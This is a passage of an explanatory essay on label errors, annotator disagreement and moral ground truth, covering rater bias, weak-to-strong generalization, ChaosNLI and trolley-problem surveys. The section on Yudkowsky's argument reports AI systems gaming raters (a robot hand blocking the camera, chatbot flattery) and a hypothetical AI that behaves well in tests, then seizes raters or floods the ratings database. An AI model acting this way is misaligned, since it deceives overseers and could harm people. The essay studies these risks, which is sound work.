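The experiment used a small dataset, TweetNLP, and took the experts' labels as correct, although both sides of some disputes about parts of speech may be defensible. But the crowd's errors seem to resemble errors in real datasets, since their losses were distributed much like those of mistakes that human checkers confirmed in a set of film reviews.

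### Yudkowsky's argument about raters

The people who rate a chatbot's answers may also share blind spots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes this the basis of one entry in a long list of reasons to expect powerful AI to be lethal. Tyre and Wentworth (2023), in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, quote the entry and debate it at length. Yudkowsky holds that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". In steps, the argument is roughly this:

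1. In some situations, raters reliably give high scores to things that they would not want if they understood them.
2. These errors are regular enough that a short description can predict them.
3. The best predictor of the ratings therefore predicts the errors as well as the sound judgements.
4. A system that learned the ratings perfectly and maximised them perfectly would favour the cases in which raters err.
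5. If the system were powerful enough, this would kill the raters.

Step 3 describes the same problem as the night-time cats example, and the tweets show it happening on a small scale. Steps 4 and 5 add something new, because acting to maximise ratings is different from predicting them. Wentworth, who defends the argument in the dialogue, points out that it is conditional. It describes what would happen if an AI optimised hard for ratings and leaves open whether training on ratings would produce such an AI.

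A well-known example from robotics illustrates steps 1 and 2. In 2017, Amodei and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand using people's judgements of how well it was grasping a ball. The system learned to hold the hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people watching.

Flattery by chatbots is a likely example of a learned error. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, note that AI assistants tend to agree with their users' misconceptions. Citing work by Sharma and others, they think the probable cause is too much reliance on human feedback. A rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will prefer an answer that agrees. A confident tone could mislead raters in a similar way, because someone who can't check a claim has to go by how the answer reads, and a reward model can detect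 an assertive style far more easily than the truth. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the remark by Mallen and colleagues is tentative about the cause and includes no measurement of how often raters make either mistake.

Tyre mainly asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic and not just a drawback. Wentworth agrees that small errors are tolerable if the reward model is roughly right everywhere, but he worries that in some situations ratings are far from what people want. In one of his everyday examples, a theme park visitor might spend 95% of the day in queues, but the queues make up perhaps 30% of the memory, so a rating given that evening is predictably too high. At the other extreme, he imagines a powerful AI locking the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button, or filling the ratings database with approvals.

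Tyre replies that raters would punish such behaviour heavily if it came up in training. He also suggests that "don't hurt people" is a much simpler idea than a detailed model of the rating process, so training would instil it first, and it might persist. Wentworth answers with a case in which developers test the AI in a simulation. An AI that cares about ratings would leave the simulated people alone, because the real raters outside would mark it down for harming them. Once it could reach the real raters, it would seize them for the sake of the same ratings. A harmless AI and a rating-maximiser would therefore both behave well in the test, and training rewards high ratings over honest conduct whenever the two conflict.

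Tyre notices that his hope depends on a delicate balance in how far the AI generalises. It must get from "don't stab" and "don't shoot" to a broad rule about people's bodies, or it will find some method of harm that nobody thought to penalise. But it must not go as far as "do whatever the raters would approve of", which fits the same training examples and also explains the raters' mistakes. He ends the dialogue half persuaded and wary of confident predictions about superintelligence.

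### Why robustness to label noise is only a partial answer

One reply to Yudkowsky, based on the digit experiments of Rolnick and colleagues, is that if networks can learn well despite twenty noisy labels for each correct one, biased ratings should make an AI slightly worse, not deadly.

But those networks learned the digits despite the errors because the correct label was still the most common one, whereas Yudkowsky's argument concerns cases where most raters prefer the wrong answer. The tweets suggest that a network will usually learn the majority's answer in such cases, and the digit experiments give no reason to expect otherwise. The digit experiments do show, though, that rater errors can be "regular and predictable" without being dangerous.

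Average accuracy can also mislead when another system searches for the highest score. A reward model might correctly score 990 out of 1,000 possible answers on a scale from 0 to 10, but give 11 to the other ten, which are all flattering nonsense. The model is 99% accurate, but a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer will pick one of those ten every time.

Real chatbots are not perfect maximisers. They get most of their abilities from pre-training, and developers usually penalise them during later training for straying too far from what the pre-trained model would have written. Defenders of current methods argue that this makes spectacular strategies, such as bribing or threatening raters, unlikely, and today's systems do mostly work. The penalty protects much less against mild failures. It discourages text that is improbable under the pre-trained model, but flattery and confidently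 stated myths are not improbable, since people write both all the time.

Today's systems mostly work, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems, because raters miss the errors at issue. If raters and developers all believe the same falsehood, a chatbot that repeats it will get good ratings in both training and evaluation. A fair test has to score the model against better labels than the ones used to train it.

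### Strong models with weak teachers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model in place of a fallible human. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new items, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They kept the correct labels to score the result, and measured the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered. For example, suppose the small model scores 60% and the large model would score 90% after training on correct labels. If the large model scores 75% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

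All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the large students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the smallest teachers, but over 40% in some cases where teacher and student were closer in size. The task closest to Yudkowsky's argument was predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, and on it the students usually recovered only about 10%.

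The student models learned some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which can't happen unless they share some errors. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on the correct labels often rose early in training and then fell, all within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct labels.

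Some shared mistakes happen because the items are hard, not because the models copied wrong labels. Two similar models would get many of the same hard items wrong even if both had trained on correct labels, so the agreement figures don't measure exactly how much harm the wrong labels did.

Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable model will always learn its teacher's errors more faithfully. Burns and colleagues suspect that pre-trained models have difficulty fitting another model's errors when fine-tuning data is limited. They expect plain training on unlimited data to end in perfect imitation of the teacher.

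Their further experiments show that a student improves on its labels much less when it can predict the errors. In one, the teacher was given only some of the student's internal features, so the student could reproduce the teacher's labels exactly and barely improved on them. When the researchers replaced these errors with random ones at the same rate, the student did far better than its labels. In another experiment, they made imitation trivial by adding the teacher's label to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

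The researchers also tried a form of sharpening, an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It works when the student already leans towards the right answer. When the question included the teacher's verdict, average recovery was still only about 5%.

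Human errors may be easier for a language model to imitate than a smaller model's errors. The model trains on an enormous amount of human writing, including human mistakes, but has much less reason to have learned a smaller model's quirks. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be too optimistic about human supervision for this reason. But the same writing also includes the work of people who know better, and a student can draw on that when a rater is wrong.

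### What the student inherits

A theoretical result explains why two sets of labels with the same amount of error can have such different effects. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study linear models that train to minimise squared error. In the simplest version, the teacher's error $e$ splits into a part that the student is able to represent, $e_{\text{in}}$, and a part that it isn't, $e_{\text{out}}$. If $A$ is the error the student would have even with perfect labels, then

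$$\text{teacher's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

The student reproduces the first part in full and filters out the second, so its error is lower than its teacher's exactly when $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is larger than $A$. Li and Cai give an example with two groups of teachers, each with an average squared error of 5. The student has an error of 3 after learning from one group and 6 after learning from the other, depending only on whether it can represent the teachers' largest error.

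In this setting, giving the student a richer representation can only increase the share of the teacher's error that it inherits, although it may also reduce $A$. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes, but the theorem assumes a linear model and, in this form, unlimited data. The networks in the OpenAI experiments were fine-tuned on limited data and had already learned much that favoured the correct answers. Neither result shows what would happen with a very capable model and a very large number of human ratings.

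Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't always reveal whether a student has improved on its teacher. They construct two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' answers and the trained students are identical, but the correct answers differ. Learning from the first teacher makes the student worse than that teacher in one situation and better in the other. Comparing several teachers doesn't solve the problem, because their disagreements show how their errors differ but can't reveal an error they all share. Adding some correct labels does solve it, and Li and Cai show that the number required depends on how much about the target remains unresolved, which can be far less than the student's full complexity.

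### Models trained to err on cue

A model trained to give a wrong answer may still contain the information needed for the right one. Mallen and colleagues tested this by deliberately training models to make errors. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of true-or-false and similar two-way questions, which produced 96 models. The training label was correct when the name "Alice" appeared with a question, and followed a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he marks 48 + 17 = 75 true and 48 + 17 = 65 false.

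The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the correct answers in Alice's contexts. They applied the same probes in Bob's contexts, where the model's output followed the mistake. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference between untruthful and truthful performance. It recovered 75% when trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. The results varied by subject, and on a set of science questions the probe recovered only 40% in this harder test.

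So training a model to produce an error needn't erase what it knows. This is relevant to Tyre's suggestion that raters who could read everything an AI knows might give ratings safe enough to train on. Wentworth answers "maybe", and adds that people with that much access to an AI's internals would have better options than training it on ratings.

Fine-tuning gave these models both Bob's mistakes and Alice's correct answers, with a name to tell the two apart, so keeping track of both helped them fit the data. A chatbot with biased raters may lack this advantage. If all the raters make the same mistake, no label in their data contradicts it, and the correct answer has to come from pre-training. The probes also needed questions with trustworthy labels. Mallen and colleagues used easy questions for their most demanding test because people can check those, but raters who don't suspect that they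 are wrong about a question may count it as easy.

All these experiments could measure how far a model had copied its labels' mistakes because the researchers could check the labels against experts' tags, withheld correct labels, or the rules of arithmetic. In practice, a mistake that every rater shares may go unnoticed for years, and a model may reproduce it with high confidence. It is still a mistake, because there is a fact that would show the label is wrong.

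## Labels that have no single correct answer

Annotators can also disagree when none of them has made a mistake. This happens mainly because the item lacks a needed fact, its wording has two readings, a word is vague, or the annotators have different values. Asking whether more information about the item would settle its label helps tell these causes apart.

### Four reasons for a split

Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, asked raters whether a photograph of a meal showed Thanksgiving, and whether the people in white coats in another photograph were physicians. Most raters answered that they were unsure. The first picture didn't show the date or the occasion, and many people besides doctors wear white coats. In both cases, the missing fact would settle the label. The host could say whether the meal was a Thanksgiving dinner, and even if everyone who was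 there has forgotten, the label still has a right answer, although nobody can find it out. Items like these are underspecified, and annotators who have to guess will probably disagree.

Sometimes the annotators have all the facts but read the question differently. In the published version of the same study, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) point out that people can disagree about whether "bird" applies to a picture of a bird. A drawing of a robin fits the label if "bird" means that the image depicts a bird, but not if it means that a real bird was in front of the camera. The person who wrote the label can say which they meant, which annotators can't learn by studying the drawing. Similarly, annotators may disagree about whose car was towed in the sentence "Anna told Maria that her car had been towed", and the writer can tell them.

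This works only if the writer had one reading in mind and somebody can find out which. A developer who typed "bird" into a list of labels may never have thought about drawings of birds. In that case there is no intention to discover, and the developer has to decide what the label will mean.

A vague word causes a different problem. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. Suppose two annotators watch a film of someone swatting a fly and know the exact speed of the hand. They could still disagree, because nothing in English fixes how hard a movement must be to count as forceful. A developer could set a threshold, just as a labelling guide might define a child as anyone under 13. That would make the labels more consistent, but it would do so by replacing the vague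 question with a sharper one. (Some philosophers think that vague words do have exact boundaries, which nobody can know. Even on that view, more evidence about the hand would not reveal the right label.)

Conflicts of value are common in the data that developers use to train chatbots. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) gives an example from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. A user wants to steal a car and doesn't care that it is illegal. One answer repeats that theft is illegal and dangerous, and suggests taking an Uber or Lyft instead. The other says that the law exists for a reason and that everyone would be better off if people followed it. A rater who wants chatbots to be practical might prefer the first answer, while one who thinks the user needs a moral reminder might prefer the second.

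More facts could change some raters' minds, for instance evidence that lectures make people more likely to steal. But two raters can agree on all the likely effects of an answer and still weigh them differently, as people do with the trolley problem.

Questions of taste can also lack a single correct answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a manual analysis of 100 randomly chosen disagreements between raters from each of two datasets in which people had compared chatbot answers. Some raters disagreed about how an answer should be organised, others about whether the chatbot should have refused a request, and others about which of two refusals was better.

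A label is inherently ambiguous in the strict sense when no single answer is established as correct even when the relevant facts are known. Only vague words and conflicts of value cause this. An item is instead underspecified if a fact is missing, or if its wording can be read two ways and someone can find out which meaning was intended. All four cases can look the same in a table of labels.

Researchers often classify disagreements by where they arise, which doesn't show whether more information would resolve them. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, groups the sources into data factors such as ambiguous text, task factors such as unclear instructions, and annotator factors such as demographics and preferences. This grouping can help someone decide what to change in an annotation project. But a missing date and a vague verb could both count as data factors, although an annotator could look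 up only the date.

### Splits that persist with more annotators

If people disagreed only because some were careless, their labels would scatter around one answer, and collecting more labels would make that answer clearer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this on natural language inference, a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. After they removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable judgements, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgements each.

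They then compared two ways of describing the judgements on each pair. One was a single bell curve, which is roughly what random mistakes around one true answer would produce. The other could combine several bell curves, which would make sense if people fell into groups with different views. The researchers fitted both to most of the judgements and checked how well each predicted the ten they had held back. Most pairs needed only one curve. But for 20% of the pairs, the combined description included a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight, and it rarely predicted worse than the single curve.

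So on about a fifth of the pairs, a sizeable minority gave a different answer for reasons other than random error. The minority may not have had a good reason, because a shared misconception, such as the one about Sydney, would also produce a stable cluster. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe the splits in their examples as legitimate differences of interpretation. The "swat" example supports that description, but they could not have reached it from the statistics alone.

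They also ran an experiment that comes close to the more-information test. They took sentences from Wikipedia and changed one word in each, such as "boating" to "picnicking", then asked whether the new version followed from the original. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw the whole original paragraph. Disagreement rose with the amount of context. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Raters who saw only the words mostly agreed that boating might or might not involve picnicking. Among those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, most thought picnicking was ruled out, but a smaller group were neutral.

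A full paragraph takes more effort to read, and tired raters make more mistakes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge this, but argue that tiredness should spread the ratings out rather than sort them into clusters. By their measure of clustering, sentences and paragraphs both produced more division than single words, with no significant difference between the two. A more serious limitation is that the paragraphs were just the surrounding text and weren't chosen to supply a missing fact. The experiment shows that extra context doesn't reliably reduce disagreement, but a sentence saying whether anyone had a picnic would presumably have settled the matter.

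### ChaosNLI and its 100 labels per item

A year later, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built a dataset called ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. For 3,113 of the items, annotators judged whether a statement was definitely correct given a context, definitely incorrect, or neither. The researchers took these items from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and selected ones on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed with the majority label. The other 1,532 items were the whole development set of a related task, in which people choose the more likely explanation for how a very short story got from its beginning to its end.

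The researchers wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use agreement to judge the quality of the work. Instead they tested workers on easy items, where more than 95% of people had given the same answer. On the SNLI and MNLI items, about 40% of applicants failed the opening test. About one in ten items in the real work was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on these checks fell below 75%.

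Many splits remained after this filtering. One context describes a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the statement is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Of the 100 annotators, 50 called this definitely correct and 50 chose "neither". Two of the reasons for a split may apply here. "Falling" is vague enough that it might or might not cover a slow glide, and nothing in the context indicates whether the person was in any danger.

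Other splits disappeared once enough people had answered. Three of the original five annotators thought that a woman wearing headphones on a bench must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said that she might or might not be. If 7% of people hold the minority view, the chance that at least three of five annotators will hold it is only about 0.3%, but SNLI and MNLI each had about 10,000 items to choose from, so a few such flukes were likely. The original annotators may also have understood the task differently. Overall, the majority label changed for 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items. A three-to-two vote is therefore weak evidence both that an item is ambiguous and that the winning answer is correct.

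With 100 labels per item, the proportions were much more stable. Nie and colleagues had a new group of people label 200 items from each of the three sources, again with 100 labels per item. They compared the two groups using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The distance between the groups was 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.30 to 0.38 between the annotators' labels and a uniform distribution. How people in a given population divide over a question therefore seems to be repeatable.

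ChaosNLI doesn't show how common such splits are in SNLI and MNLI as a whole, because the researchers picked items that had already divided people. The average entropy, which measures how evenly labels are spread, was 0.80 for the selected items, compared with 0.31 in a pilot with SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The short stories are more informative here because the researchers used every item in the set. On most of those items, people either agreed strongly or split quite evenly.

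The splits may arise because some annotators misjudge the effect of logical words. "Some cats are asleep" implies that some animals are asleep, but "no cats are asleep" doesn't imply that no animals are. If people often made mistakes on inferences like this, many of the splits would be errors. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) tested this idea on the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI, using a rule-based program to sort the statements by whether they contained words such as "no", "few", "most" and "only", which affect what can be inferred from a sentence.

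Statements with these logical words had slightly more disagreement, but sorting items this way explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in disagreement between them. Using all 20 of the program's logical features, drawn from both sentences, raised the figure to 5%. Even the small average difference is uncertain, because Choi calculated that it could become negligible if the program's mistakes fell on the most misleading items. The kind of disagreement didn't detectably change with the logical words. The existing VariErr dataset records which labels were errors for 498 of the items, and the share of errors was about the same with and without the words.

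Mistakes with these particular words therefore explain few of the disagreements, at least among items chosen for low agreement. Choi suggests researchers should look more closely at world knowledge and how people interpret what a speaker implies, but does not measure how much of the variation these explain.

### Human label variation

Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the competing views can't all be right. In one of her examples, someone who is asked "Everything ok?" replies "I'm just mad at my agent". An annotator who has to label this reply yes or no could defend either choice, since the speaker is upset but apparently not in serious trouble.

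The term covers all four reasons annotators disagree, so it is broader than inherent ambiguity. Two annotators who guess differently about the Thanksgiving dinner may both have sensible reasons, but only one of their labels is correct.

In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) describe how attitudes to disagreement over labels have changed over several decades. Early researchers in language technology mostly treated it as noise and tried to remove it. Later ones found that it could help them build better models. Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that developers should now preserve it as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it reflects the diversity of human values and chatbots increasingly influence people's decisions and political beliefs.

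Xu and colleagues are mainly concerned with data in which raters choose between chatbot answers. They report that *Diverging Preferences* found that raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in its two datasets, and that pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. Yet major public datasets of this kind either use one rater per example or reduce several ratings to one. Xu and colleagues recognise that some situations require a single decision, and they suggest courts as a model, because courts publish dissenting opinions alongside the majority's binding ruling.

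The claim that variation has value in itself is about what matters, so no accuracy score could refute it. It is most convincing when labelers disagree about values, because removing a minority's labels then removes that minority's view of how a chatbot should behave. It is less convincing when they disagree because they lack a fact. A 60–40 split over whether a meal was a Thanksgiving dinner is worth recording as a sign of uncertainty, but if the host later says whether it was, there is little reason to keep the mistaken labels.

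The argument also depends on who the annotators are. If the aim is to represent people's values, accurately recording how a few dozen similar people disagreed won't achieve it. Xu and colleagues accept this and recommend recruiting annotators as a survey organisation would, with quotas for different groups. They also admit that genuine variation is still difficult to tell from error in practice.

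### How far a split depends on the question

ChaosNLI found nearly the same split in two groups that answered the same question. Parrish and colleagues instead asked their second group a different question. Their images came from a contest in which ten participants looked for pictures that a vision model might mislabel. The participants submitted 10,668 different pairs of an image and a label, using 23 labels such as "bird", "child" and "coach". For each pair, 19 raters from the United States, India and Canada said whether the label applied. The researchers then selected 8,326 pairs on which these raters had disagreed with each other or with a model. For each of these, 14 new raters saw a machine's answer and said whether it was correct.

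The researchers called a pair ambiguous if neither "yes" nor "no" received at least 66% of the combined votes, and 38.5% of all pairs were ambiguous. Even among the 2,781 pairs with the label "bird", 1,433 were ambiguous, while 1,305 were a clear yes and 43 were a clear no. The share of ambiguous pairs would presumably be much lower for ordinary photographs, since the contestants were looking for difficult ones.

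Many of the ambiguous pairs may also have a right answer. "Unsure" was the most common response to 2,039 pairs in the first task, and the pictures may have left out a fact the raters needed, as with the meal and the white coats. Parrish and colleagues advise developers to accept that "there is not, and cannot be, one singular 'gold standard'" in data labelling. Their results support that advice for some labels, but not for those where the picture only lacks a fact, such as the date of the meal.

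Changing the question moved 35.8% of the 8,326 pairs to a different category. Only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no, and the others that moved went into or out of the ambiguous category. For a picture whose caption names a red-breasted flycatcher, 12 of the 19 raters in the first group were unsure whether the label "bird" applied. When the second group learned that a machine had answered "no", 13 of the 14 raters said the machine was wrong. Answers also differed between countries for another image, where 92% of the American raters accepted the label "bird" and 86% of the Indian raters were unsure.

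Dsouza and Kovatchev make a stronger objection to treating ambiguity as a property of items. They took 720 conversations from the Anthropic dataset, each with two possible chatbot answers, and had two students judge each one, from a pool of 33 computer science graduate students. In one task the students rated each answer's quality from 1 to 5, and in the other they said which answer was better and whether the difference was small or large. Dsouza and Kovatchev counted a judgement as ambiguous when the two students' scores differed by at least three points, which happened for about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons.

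Most items that divided the students in one task did not divide them in the other. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, where 1 would mean that the sets were identical. Dsouza and Kovatchev also had several language models label the same data, and the overlap between the items that divided the models and those that divided the students was below 0.07. They conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous" and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

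An overlap of 0.25 is low, but unrelated sets of these sizes would overlap by only about 0.11 to 0.15, depending on how one counts the two answers in each conversation. The same calculation for the two tasks in the bird study gives 0.55, but ambiguous pairs were so common there that chance would give 0.39. In both studies, some items tended to divide people under either wording, and many others divided them under only one.

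Two annotators are also too few to show how many items are ambiguous. If a population is evenly divided over an answer, two people chosen at random will agree half the time, and the item will look unambiguous. The three-point cut-off makes the count less stable still, since scores of 1 and 4 count as ambiguous but scores of 2 and 4 do not. The students weren't entirely consistent with themselves either. Their ratings implied the same preference they later stated in only 60% of cases, or 88% if a tie counts as compatible with either choice.

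Rating replies also requires a different judgment from comparing them. A strict student might give the two replies to the car thief scores of 1 and 2, while a lenient one gives them 4 and 5. The students differ by three points on each reply, so both ratings count as ambiguous, but they agree about which reply is better. Neither student's labels are wrong. The students disagree about how good a reply has to be to deserve a high score, which depends on where they draw the line for a vague word, and they don't need to draw that line to compare the replies. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which probably made such differences more common.

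The language models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, are a poor substitute for a second group of people. Their results suggest items that divide humans don't necessarily divide small models, but they can't show whether the same items would divide nurses, retired people or students in another country.

Some questions about a conversation or a photograph may have no correct answer, however well the task is designed. Dsouza and Kovatchev are right that such an item is rarely ambiguous under every possible question. For example, people can agree about which of two replies is better even when no fact settles whether either of them is good. To make disagreements between annotators interpretable, a project therefore has to record the exact wording of the question and who answered it, along with the votes.

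## Trolley-problem judgements and the case against a single true label

Trolley cases are a good test of whether a labelling question can lack an established answer, because philosophers specify the facts that an annotator might otherwise have to guess. Philosophers have argued about the cases for almost sixty years. Psychologists have also put them to tens of thousands of people, which provides evidence of how much the answers depend on who is asked and how the case is worded.

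### The cases and the theories that divide over them

The British philosopher Philippa Foot gave the earliest version in the modern debate in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She compared two people who can each save five people by causing one person's death. The driver of a runaway tram can steer from a track where five men are working onto a track where one man is working. A judge can stop rioters from killing five hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man, but thought most people would be appalled by the judge. The puzzle is why these judgements differ when the numbers are the same.

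One explanation was the doctrine of double effect, which Catholics used in debates about abortion. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but don't intend, even when it would be wrong to intend the same harm as an end or a means. Foot illustrates the difference by supposing that the victim might escape. If the man on the track clung to the side of the tunnel and survived, the driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. If the innocent man proved hard to hang, the judge would have to find another way to kill him, because the plan depends on his death.

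Foot had once found this convincing but came to prefer an explanation that distinguishes negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, from positive duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would have to injure one man to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

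Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, named the trolley problem in 1976 and added the footbridge case. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced Foot's driver with a bystander. The driver has fainted, and the bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto the side track. A bystander who does nothing lets the five people ahead die but doesn't kill them. If killing one person is worse than letting five die, as Foot's explanation suggests, the bystander must not throw the switch. Thomson thought he may throw it, so she needed a different explanation.

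In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very large man. Pushing the man off would kill him, but his body would stop the trolley and save the five. Everyone Thomson had asked said that pushing was wrong. Thomson's loop case challenges the natural explanation that pushing uses the man, whereas the man on the side track dies as a side effect. In the loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, and only the body of the one man on it stops the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs the man to be there, just as he does on the bridge, but Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference.

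In 1985, Thomson's own explanation was that a bystander may redirect an existing threat onto fewer people if the steps he takes don't themselves infringe anyone's rights. Turning a trolley onto another track doesn't in itself infringe the rights of the man there, since he would have no complaint if it somehow missed him. Shoving someone off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. Thomson admitted that it wasn't clear to her why morality should make an exception only for redirecting threats. Part of the explanation's appeal was that it agreed with her intuitions about the cases.

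Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's total welfare. On the simplest version of their view, the bystander must divert the trolley in one case and push the man in the other, because four more people survive each time.

| Theory | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple utilitarianism | Required | Required | Required |
| Double effect | Permissible | Disputed, because it is unclear whether the bystander intends the death | Forbidden |
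| Foot's ranking of duties, applied to a bystander | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Thomson in 1985 | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden |

Supporters of all four views can agree on who dies and how, but they disagree about how much it matters whether someone kills or lets die, whether they intend the death or only foresee it, and whether they infringe a right.

### How people answer

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest survey of these three cases, which collected answers from about 70,000 people in ten languages through a website. Visitors saw the cases in random order, each with two pictures and the question "What should the man in blue do?" The researchers kept only countries where at least 200 people had answered all three. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to divert the trolley in the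 switch case, 72% chose to divert it in the loop case, and 51% chose to push the man off the footbridge.

In every country, acceptance was highest for the switch case, lower for the loop case and lowest for the footbridge case, but its level varied. People in the United States were much more willing to sacrifice one person than people in China or Japan, and Asian countries also differed widely from one another. Among the countries with large samples, the gap between the switch and loop cases was similar, but the gap between the loop and footbridge cases varied, which suggests that culture strongly influences answers to the footbridge case.

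Awad and colleagues found that acceptance of the sacrifice was higher in countries with more relational mobility, where people can more easily form new relationships and leave old ones. The correlation was 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge, and the link remained after they controlled for national income, religiosity and individualism. They suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that make them seem untrustworthy. Earlier studies had found that being willing to sacrifice someone has this effect, but they covered only Western participants, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

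The respondents were volunteers with internet access, and they were not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in an optional questionnaire, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32, and 73% had a college education. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, interviewed people in a Nicaraguan farming village of about 350 and found them more accepting of sacrifice than previously studied populations. Other researchers had found the lowest acceptance on record among the Yali of Papua, Indonesia, and attributed it largely to fear that the dead man's family would take revenge. If they are right, some of the Yali were weighing a consequence that the scenario doesn't mention. That part of the difference comes from an underspecified item, and adding a sentence that rules out revenge might remove it.

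The website that hosted the survey was built mainly for a related project, the Moral Machine, in which visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 2018, its organisers published results from about 40 million decisions. People generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences differed between countries. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of largely Asian countries.

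### The argument in four steps

None of these figures by itself shows that a trolley case has no true label, since people also disagree about sums. The argument needs a claim about what could settle the matter:

1. An item has a ground truth only if some standard settles its label, whoever does the labelling.
2. For a trolley case, the candidates are what most people say, what experts say, what an ethical theory implies, and what people would say after full reflection.
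3. Each candidate either leaves the case open or gives answers that change with the population, the theory or the framing.
4. So nobody has established a single label for the case as the true one.

Step 4 concerns only what anyone has established, so it is weaker than the claim that no true label exists. The argument also depends on the list in step 2 being complete. The law is one possible addition, and English courts have traditionally refused to accept that saving other lives excuses a deliberate killing. Adding it would settle what a court would decide, but not whether the bystander would have acted wrongly.

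The argument doesn't make every moral label doubtful. Majority vote is no better a standard for slavery than for trolley problems, since majorities in some societies once accepted slavery. But experts now agree that slavery is wrong, and the main ethical theories and careful reflection support the same conclusion, so a developer can cite all three to justify labelling it "wrong".

### What most people say

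A developer who needs many moral labels will probably collect them from a crowd. Jiang and colleagues did this for Delphi, a language model they released in 2021. A user types a short description of an act, and Delphi returns a verdict. It gave "It's wrong" for killing a bear, "It's okay" for killing a bear to save your child, and "It's wrong" for exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child.

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) examines how Delphi was made. Delphi's training data combined five existing datasets, which took some or all of their situations from Reddit and their judgements from paid crowd workers. Where the datasets described these workers, most were white and American. Talat and colleagues point out that even a very accurate model of this kind could only reproduce the answers that the population behind its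 labels gave at the time. This is what one would expect from cross-entropy training.

Talat and colleagues mainly object to treating those answers as moral verdicts. Like Kucharski, they draw a contrast with guessing the weight of an ox, and they call it a category error to treat morality as the same sort of thing. They add that public opinion once supported slavery, and that in some parts of Europe most people still hold hostile views of Roma.

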